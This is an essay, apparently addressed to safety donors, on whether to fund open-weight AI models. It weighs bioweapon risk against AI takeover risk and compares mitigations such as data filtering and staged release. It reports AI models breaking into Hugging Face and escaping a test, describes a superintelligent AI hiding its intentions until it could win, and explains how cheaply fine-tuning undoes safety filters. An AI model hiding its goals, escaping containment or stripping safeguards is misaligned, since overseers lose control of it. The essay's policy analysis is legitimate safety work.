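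These figures are much closer to Greenblatt's than they look, because Righetti's central estimates are medians, and a few very bad possibilities can pull an average well above the median. If his uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a common assumption for quantities like this, the average is nearly 60,000. If AI also helped attackers discover dangerous new viruses, his median would be 50,000 and the average over 200,000. Greenblatt's 100,000 is between those two averages.

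In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

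An increase of 1.2 percentage points means 30,000 extra deaths a year if the average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, and 360,000 if it kills as many as COVID-19. The total therefore depends more on the size of the epidemic than on most of the details about AI.

Both studies examine what would happen if models had certain abilities. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, even the top of the estimated range for mid-2025 models was just below the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. Newer models may have exceeded it.

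It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from open weights. The experts thought the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The model protections that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about included keeping the weights closed. Because the 0.4% estimate combines these protections with DNA screening, we can't tell how much risk would remain if the weights were public and the screening was good.

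### How much would research have to help?

Greenblatt weighs these deaths against the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems much more capable than today's seize control from humans. He puts the chance at roughly 30%, and thinks open models reduce it by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

We can calculate how large the reduction would have to be:

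break-even fall in takeover risk = expected deaths from open models ÷ deaths from a takeover

If a takeover killed all 8 billion people alive, open models that caused 100,000 deaths a year would have to lower the risk of takeover by 0.00125 percentage points a year to break even. They would do more good than harm if a year of having them reduced the risk from 30% to below 29.99875%. At 305,000 deaths a year, the top of Righetti's range, a reduction of 0.004 points would be enough.

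Greenblatt expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through takeover and other causes, and he doesn't assume that a takeover would kill everyone. If takeover caused all the expected deaths, a takeover would kill about two-thirds of humanity on average, and the break-even fall would be about 0.0019 points.

Someone who thinks the chance of takeover is only 1% would need open models to reduce it by the same number of percentage points, but that is a larger share of the total risk. The share is 1/800, compared with 1/24,000 for Greenblatt.

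This means that even small benefits would outweigh the expected harm, but it doesn't show that open models provide them. Nobody can measure a change of a thousandth of a percentage point in takeover risk. Greenblatt says he won't fully justify his view that the benefits are larger than the harm, because it depends on hard questions about the value of extra safety research and public awareness.

Open models could also raise takeover risk, for example by helping more developers build powerful systems sooner. An increase of only 0.00125 percentage points would double the expected deaths. Greenblatt thinks open models probably do harm by helping general AI research outside the companies, though he speculates that free models could slow progress by cutting the leading companies' profits and therefore their investment. Whether open models raise or lower takeover risk therefore matters much more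 than whether bioweapons would kill 50,000 people a year or 200,000.

### What changes when the donor funds one model

Greenblatt compared a world with dangerous open models to a world without them. If Kimi K3.1 Pro or another open model has already passed his threshold, a donor can no longer choose the second world, and most of the expected deaths will happen whatever the donor does. The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is only weak evidence that no open model has passed the threshold, since even a 1% yearly chance would usually mean decades without one.

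A donor could believe that open models are good overall and still be right to reject a particular one, because a new model's share of the total research benefit may be much smaller than its share of the total harm. Suppose all open models together lower takeover risk by 0.01 percentage points a year. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, eight times the number of deaths Greenblatt thinks they would cause. A new model that added 1% to both the benefit and the harm would save 8,000 lives and cause 1,000 deaths. But a model that added 0.1% to the benefit and 2% to the harm would save 800 lives and cause 2,000 deaths.

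A model that is weaker than the best open models but comes with all its training data and checkpoints would add very little to misuse, because attackers already have better models. It would add perhaps 0.1% of the yearly harm if it were unusually cheap to run. It could add much more to research, because few models of that size have public training data.

The training recipe could do more damage than the model. Suppose the recipe helped a company publish a stronger open model a month sooner, and that model was the first one dangerous enough to cause 100,000 deaths a year. The extra month would cause about 8,300 deaths. If another company was about to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the recipe would cause almost no additional deaths.

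A model above the open frontier would do more harm directly. If it were the first open model at that level and others caught up three months later, its lead would cause 25,000 deaths. If companies stopped publishing their strongest models and the donor's model stayed ahead for 11 months, its lead would cause about 92,000 deaths.

| Invented case | Expected deaths | Fall in takeover risk needed to offset them |
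|---|---|---|
| Weaker model adds 0.1% to the yearly harm | 100 a year | 0.00000125 points a year |
| Its recipe brings a dangerous open model forward by a month | 8,300 | 0.0001 points |
| Stronger model is three months ahead of other open models | 25,000 | 0.0003 points |
| Stronger model is 11 months ahead | 92,000 | 0.0011 points |

Outside researchers would also get a stronger model months early. But they could do many of the same experiments on the weaker model, so only the extra findings can justify the extra deaths expected from releasing the stronger one. Those findings would come mainly from studies that need both a very capable model and its full training history, and there are few such studies so far. The weaker model is therefore the better choice for most donors, unless its training recipe would speed up other developers a lot.

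### When would Greenblatt change his mind?

Greenblatt thinks publishing weights will probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research. He suggests a threshold of 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power), which would mean making a year's worth of improvements in eight months.

No published test seems to measure this speed-up directly for an open model. Amazon's comparison gives a rough indication, because AI research involves many long software projects. On the comparison's longest software tasks, the best open model scored less than a third as much as Claude Fable 5.2, so open models are probably much further from this threshold than closed ones.

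He would also change his mind if a model could replicate autonomously, meaning it could copy itself to new computers, keep the copies running and adapt when something went wrong. OpenAI's models showed part of this ability when they broke into Hugging Face, and closed models have done much better than open ones on AISI's simulated networks. But none of this required a model to pay for computers or survive attempts to shut it down, so it doesn't show that even closed models can replicate autonomously.

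His remaining threshold is about helping skilled people develop new biological weapons, rather than helping amateurs make known ones. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more biological designs than before, which could greatly speed up a skilled attacker's search for dangerous ones. In early examples, AI directs the experiments while people do the laboratory work. This is a reason to expect the threshold to matter soon, but it doesn't show whether any model has reached it.

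GovAI also warns that language models could help people remove the safeguards from open models that specialise in biology. A general-purpose model could therefore increase biological risk even if it did poorly on biology tests.

A donor has to think about where these thresholds will be when the training run ends. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tests as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier. If planning and training take a year, an open model that is only average when it comes out could be more capable than the best closed model was when the donor approved the money.

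Greenblatt guesses that large companies and governments won't want to publish models past these thresholds, although they might underestimate what a model can do. A donor-funded project would have less reason to withhold such a model, because it would have no product to protect and would have promised openness from the start.

### Should safety advocates fight open models?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that they shouldn't, at least for now. He thinks societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun, so campaigning for action in advance is worth the political downsides only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks AI takeover meets this condition because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, while criminal hacking doesn't because governments would step in after the first few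 billion dollars of damage.

Alexander is more worried about bioterrorism, but he expects a warning there too. The median incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism outside state programmes killed no one, and attacks with anthrax or ricin are hard to scale up. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come before a large one and lead to a ban.

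He accepts that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens in time. Righetti's estimates make this objection look serious. Even at a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, the chance of one in any two-year period is only about 2%. Small attacks are more common, but someone who makes a contagious virus might cause a pandemic on the first attempt. A ban after that attack also wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

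Alexander is also reassured that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, because this would give the developers of closed models time to warn everyone and prepare. A donor who advanced the open frontier would shorten that time.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, critics of open models worried that attackers would get an open equivalent before companies had secured their software. Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. He guessed that a model like Mythos would need about 100 H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day to run, so most people couldn't use it even if they could download it. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $4,800 a day, which is still too much for most individuals.

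Lambert also welcomed the delay before open models match closed ones, which he put at 6 to 18 months. Others expected a shorter delay. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. In May, ten weeks before Kimi K3 came out, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

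Kimi K3 was still well behind closed models at writing exploits. But it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before April, so it trailed closed models by only about three months on that task. Lambert concedes that models' hacking ability may reach a point where publishing weights is morally grey. He wants people to test for specific dangers instead of opposing open models in general. He counts on the cost of running models to keep many attackers out, but it would no longer do so if a donor trained a small model with strong hacking abilities.

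### Who should control the most capable models?

Many supporters of open models worry more about a few companies controlling AI than about attacks. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, points out that someone with a full model can do much more than a customer of a restricted service, because they can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better one. He argues that if regulation kept full models inside a few companies, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else who wanted power would try to join, steal from or copy them. He would regulate risky uses of AI and let as many people as possible use it for defence.

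Konwinski's recent example of a company using its control is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected. Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use. The July industry letter, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), argues that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

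These are good reasons to want strong open models to exist, but another one would do little to counter concentrated power if it were weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model stronger than any existing open model would do more, but it would also help attackers more, so the benefit and harm from the weights tend to increase together.

Training know-how is different because good recipes are scarce. Publishing one would help more organisations build their own models, which would spread power but also add developers who might be careless. The shortage of chips limits both effects.

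Howard's trust in broad participation makes most sense for software, because once defenders fix a flaw, every user can install the fix. It makes less sense for pandemics, where a single successful attacker could leave millions of people needing vaccines.

### Should developers have to show that a release is safe?

Amodei makes this argument about biology in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He worries that capable models could let attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

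Amodei says a ban on American businesses using open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. His plan would need even China to take part.

Scott Alexander finds the statement ambiguous. Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By then, Amodei's praise might not apply to any strong open model. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it would benefit if the tests kept strong open competitors off the market.

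Amodei is most concerned that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States. He thinks it doesn't matter whether that government publishes the weights, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret. He doesn't discuss donor-funded training recipes, but by the same reasoning a full recipe could be a bigger problem than published weights, because it could help the government train that model. He sees chip controls as the most direct defence, and a recipe would matter less if those controls worked.

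*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. It warns that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. In their shorter article, Özcan and colleagues propose judging whether a model of a given ability is safe to release under current conditions. This makes sense for biology, because good DNA screening could make the same model much less dangerous.

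Applying this rule strictly would block some harmless releases. A developer could hardly prove that a strong general-purpose model would never help someone make a weapon, and withholding a model weaker than Kimi would protect almost nobody. The rule is most useful for a model more capable than any existing open model, because the donor's decision would then determine whether attackers get a new capability.

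### Why paying for a model differs from tolerating one

Greenblatt advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against open models that reach his threshold for amateurs. He won't campaign for these models either, because he sees releasing them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also tells readers not to take his post as an endorsement.

Alexander argues against opposing releases of open models, mostly because a fight with their supporters would be politically damaging. That reason doesn't apply to donors who decline to fund a model, since they can do so without a political fight.

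Funding a model also has different consequences from staying silent about one. Moonshot will probably publish its next model if a donor says nothing about it, but a donor-funded model might never exist without the donor. Artzi observes that volunteers can build open-source software by giving their time, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy, which someone has to pay for. *Beyond the Binary* groups funders with developers as "Builders & Enablers".

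Greenblatt says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for an AI company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of passing his threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. The same objection seems to apply to foundations. If nine out of ten foundations judged a model too dangerous to fund, the tenth could still fund it, and the others couldn't reverse the release. A donor who disagrees with most people who have seen the same evidence should therefore suspect that their own estimate is too optimistic.

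Donors also have other uses for the money. If a donor could save a life elsewhere for an illustrative $5,000, the $900 million needed to run five large clusters for a year would save 180,000 lives. The model would have to lower takeover risk by more than 0.002 percentage points to do as much good, before counting any harm. A $20 million project like Arcee's would only have to do as much good as saving 4,000 lives. Most safety donors would compare the model with other safety work instead, but that standard could be just as hard to meet.

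Konwinski does argue for spending the money. He wants an open "research commons", funded by philanthropy, governments and companies, where scientists from many institutions can work at the frontier. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but thinks having less money might push researchers towards methods those laboratories overlook. If the researchers found a method that made training much cheaper, publishing it would help the private laboratories too.

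## Can donors keep the research gains and limit the spread?

A donor who funds a model can set conditions. The grant could specify what the training data must leave out, who gets access and when, how large the model may be, and which parts of the training recipe stay private. Most of these conditions limit the spread of the model, but few do much to keep training know-how from spreading. The donor could also pay for access to existing models.

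### Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data

Most safeguards fail in a fully open release, because anyone can download a checkpoint saved before the safety training. Filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining data avoids this problem, because no checkpoint has learned from them.

EleutherAI and AISI ran the most detailed public test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They first had a Llama model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A simple program then searched the training data and passed the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A small language model could check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour, and used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

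The strictest version skipped the second check and discarded every document the keyword search had caught, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. A milder version used the second check only in the last stage of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can easily game the test by always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model can't compare the options.

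The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also did clearly worse on the multiple-choice version than the unfiltered model, which had reached about 50% on the original test. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Further training on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing biology, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

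The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped in this case, but no defence the team tried stopped an attack that combined further training with supplying the abstract in the prompt.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness mattered less because anyone who could find the information could read it without a model. O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, has changed his mind and now thinks he was picturing the chatbots of the time, not agents that do the work themselves. Agents help him enormously with coding even though he already knows how to code. By the same logic, an agent that starts without knowledge of virology could still read the papers and plan the experiments.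 He worries that his paper made filtering look "too rosy" and that companies treat it as a complete solution.

### How hard is it to undo a filter?

Two studies from 2026 examine whether filtering works better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while letting them learn other biology. They tested removing individual tokens and whole documents from the training data, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

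With token filtering, the largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone planning a much larger model. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

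The second study is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' predictions about viral mutations improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, while the filtered models' predictions improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered ones.

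But most of that average loss came from retroviruses, and there was hardly any in the family that includes influenza. Training the filtered models on the missing proteins also restored their performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours, or $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Their figure is probably a little low, because they priced one of the original attacks, which restored only part of the knowledge. Still, ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

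A near-frontier model would cost more to retrain. The attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter models used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Recovery in the largest protein model took up to 0.4% of its pretraining compute, assuming the usual six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the same percentages applied to an $8 million pretraining run, the estimated cost for Trinity Large, undoing the filter would cost roughly $4,000 to $34,000. That would deter casual users, but one capable person could retrain the model and share it.

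Good data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and training documents cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain no real weapons secrets. Someone collecting truly dangerous material would need more expertise. Nobody has established how good the data has to be, so the size of this obstacle is unknown.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

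Much dangerous biology knowledge consists of specific facts, such as protocols, reagents and experimental results. Thinking Machines points out that models learn these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. Hacking relies more on general programming skill. A model that can find a flaw in order to fix it already has part of the skill needed to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely linked abilities as an unsolved problem.

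Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this distinction. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in both its midtraining data and its reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed this material and kept general coding, which lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test by less than ten points. O'Brien calls these results weak. The model is still better at hacking than the previous Kimi, and nobody has independently verified the results, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports.

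Biology filters can fail too. Casper and colleagues cite the ineffective filter in gpt-oss and another failure on a niche scientific topic. They conclude that removing a whole field works better than removing a small part of one. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a more capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering does even less to change how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering less effective against narrow behaviours than against broad areas of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as toxicity don't depend on precise knowledge. A biology filter therefore wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July.

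A donor could try to improve a model's behaviour by adding documents about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment in which this cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Adding the documents during only the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The effect shrank but persisted after post-training. This could make accidents less likely, though a determined user could probably train the improvement away.

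### What a filter costs researchers, and what the recipe gives away

Safety researchers would lose little from a biology filter. They could still study deception, sabotage and models' awareness of being tested, and would mainly lose the chance to study how a model handles dangerous biology. Biologists and doctors would lose more, especially if the filter also removed a lot of harmless science.

Filtered models are useful for research. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes a set of 18 models, one unfiltered and the others with various safeguards, along with 101 checkpoints from pretraining. Researchers can compare them to learn how a model without the filtered knowledge differs internally from one that has it. Repeating this near the frontier would require a second training run, and the donor couldn't safely publish the unfiltered model.

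A newer method could avoid the second training run. The developer arranges training so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, then deletes that part from the public version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores this way of giving different users different capabilities. Trusted researchers could keep the complete model, but the project would have to withhold that model's checkpoints from the public too, or anyone could download the deleted knowledge.

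None of this limits the spread of training know-how. A company or state with enough chips could follow the published recipe and skip the filtering step. It would have to replace the removed documents, but most of those would have come from public web pages. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it had removed. A donor should do the same, since releasing the documents would save an attacker most of the work of finding suitable text.

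Retraining from scratch would cost millions of dollars, so individual attackers would more likely fine-tune the published model or supply it with relevant documents. A public recipe matters more to organisations that can afford a full run, and filtering the donor's model would not stop them.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages, possibly ending with public weights. The lowest level is query access, in which people send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. Security teams could get this access first and use it to fix flaws before anyone else gets the model. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview.

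Hosted fine-tuning lets users train the model on their own data and choose how to score its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users can train away refusals, so this allows more misuse than query access, but the provider can monitor them and cut them off. It would suit a lot of research, since fine-tuning was much more common than examining a model's internals in the papers Miller and colleagues reviewed.

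Vetted researchers could then get white-box access, which lets them read and change the model's activations and weights. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers should usually leave fine-tuning data unrestricted while testing a model this way, because restrictions would hide the kinds of misuse they could expect after a public release. They also describe splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's server. This is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server.

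Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how much uncertainty to accept, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. These are the hardest decisions in the plan. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to recommend that stage.

Some Chinese developers already release models in stages, but the stages can be short. In an account Z.ai co-wrote, Tse and colleagues report that the company let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened it to customers, and then published the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. That was enough time for UK AISI and CAISI to test the model's hacking ability, but hardly enough for software companies to fix everything it could exploit.

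If the last stage is public weights, staged release only delays the spread. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that some future weights might only ever go to verified users. A donor could apply the same rule to the data, code and checkpoints, and let researchers work with them on the project's own servers. This would limit the spread of both the model and the know-how, and researchers with access could still do nearly all the same work.

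Vetting users would exclude many people, including some of the students and independent researchers whom openness helps most. Ai2's models became influential partly because graduate students could use them without asking permission. If one copy leaked, vetting would no longer limit the model's spread.

The grant should specify in advance who decides on each stage and what happens if the tests go badly. Otherwise the decision would fall to a team that had promised openness and wanted people to use its work.

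### Waiting, or training smaller models

A donor could also hold the finished weights until companies had published stronger ones. In 2026, a donor with a model at the level of Kimi K3 might have had to wait only a little over three months. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Metro Libre reported that Moonshot published the weights of the stronger K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

The newer models would have to be better at every dangerous task, by more than the tests' margin of error. If they were, the donor's weights would add little to misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that open models' hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Nobody can take back weights released too early, while releasing them late would only delay researchers, and vetted researchers could use the model in the meantime.

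If companies stopped publishing strong open models, the wait to release the donor's model might never end. The donor would then have paid for a model that few people could use. But withholding it would also do the most good in that case, because no other open model would be as dangerous.

Waiting until stronger weights are available elsewhere doesn't do much to limit the spread of know-how, because other developers may not have published comparable training recipes. The donor would need a separate condition for releasing the recipe. Delay makes a recipe less valuable, because methods go out of date. Arcee was using Ai2's idea and data within about two months, and would have gained less from them a year later.

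Many small models would spread fewer dangerous capabilities than one large one. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. On H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, that takes about 16,000 chip-hours, which would cost $32,000 at $2 an hour. A donor could pay for about 600 such runs with $20 million, not counting salaries and storage.

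Researchers could use those runs to test one change to the training at a time, which a single large run doesn't allow. They could also publish unfiltered versions, since models this weak add little to what attackers already have. Small models would still spread some know-how that applies to larger ones. Ai2, for example, chose the data mix for Olmo 3 partly by training models with 30 million parameters. Small models would be of little use for studying sabotage in long software projects, but researchers can use Kimi or Ergo for that.

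### Publishing only part of the recipe

A project could publish its data and checkpoints but keep private the methods that make training cheaper. Moonshot did nearly the opposite with Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, it published the weights, a technical report and software that makes the chips work faster, and claimed that its design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same compute. If another company got the full benefit of that design, $20 million of compute would do what took $50 million before.

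Safety researchers seldom need the fastest training software. To find out how a model acquired a behaviour, they need the data in its original order, the checkpoints, and code that makes the same updates to the weights. Slower code would be enough to replay a few hundred training steps. The project could keep its fastest software private, along with any method it thought the leading companies lacked.

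This would only partly address Greenblatt's worry about leaking important advances. The weights reveal much of a model's design. Researchers would also need many of the original settings to replay the training, so the project couldn't keep those secret. Ai2's work on Olmo 3 suggests that good data is among the most useful things another developer could copy. The project could let researchers search the data without downloading it, but then they couldn't repeat the training themselves.

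Staff who left would also take the private methods with them, as Ai2's did when they joined Microsoft. Withholding methods is therefore most useful for keeping a new discovery from spreading widely for some months. It would do little to stop a mid-sized company from learning standard practice.

### Paying for access to closed models

Greenblatt thinks open weights would be much less valuable to safety research if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A donor could try to buy that access instead of funding the training of an open model. This would not spread weights or training recipes, and researchers would study the most capable models directly.

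Donors can easily pay for query access, and sometimes for hosted fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in fine-tuning credits for each project. Those grants are for research on open-weight models, but a donor could fund similar credits for closed models where companies offer fine-tuning. At $50,000 each, $20 million would pay for 400 projects.

Access to activations, training data and checkpoints would be harder to buy. Companies guard these as trade secrets, and $20 million is a tiny sum to a company like OpenAI. A donor would probably need the companies' goodwill as well as money.

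Researchers would also depend on the companies' rules. O'Brien reports that safeguards in Anthropic's Fable have begun to flag some of his safety research, particularly work on making training more efficient, and that he may have to use a weaker Claude model for that work. Anthropic has reason to restrict such work, since it also helps people build more capable models. But a company that controls access can unintentionally obstruct a study, or retire a model before anyone has checked its results.

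Buying access is therefore a good substitute for open weights when researchers want to know how today's best models behave. Researchers studying how training produced that behaviour would learn much more from a fully open model, unless the company shares its checkpoints.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties only if they fall below that threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to break its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the model's weights.

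Arcee's Trinity Large is well below the threshold. It has 13 billion active parameters, and training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens would take about 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A donor planning a run of that size for release in Europe should include the cost of these duties in the grant.

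### The options compared

Donors can combine these conditions. For example, a project could filter its biology data, give vetted researchers the model first, and publish the weights once stronger open models exist.

| Condition | Limits spread of the model? | Limits spread of know-how? | What research loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology data | Partly: the model spreads without some dangerous knowledge | No | Studies of dangerous biology, some ordinary biology | Users can retrain the model or put the documents in the prompt |
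| Filter hacking data | Slightly | No | Some security research | General coding skill remains |
| Staged release ending in public weights | Delays it | Only if the recipe is staged too | Time | Nobody has agreed when to move to the next stage |
| Permanent access for vetted researchers only | Yes, unless someone leaks it | Yes, if it covers data and code | Work by people who fail or avoid vetting | One leak ends it |
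| Wait for stronger open models | Removes most of the added misuse risk | Slightly, as methods age | Time | Stronger models may never come |
| Many small models | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Studies of long, difficult tasks | Findings may not apply to larger models |
| Withhold efficiency methods | No | Partly | Exact copies of the full training process | Data and weights still reveal a lot |
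| Buy access to closed models | Yes | Yes | Most studies of training, some repeat experiments | Companies control the access |
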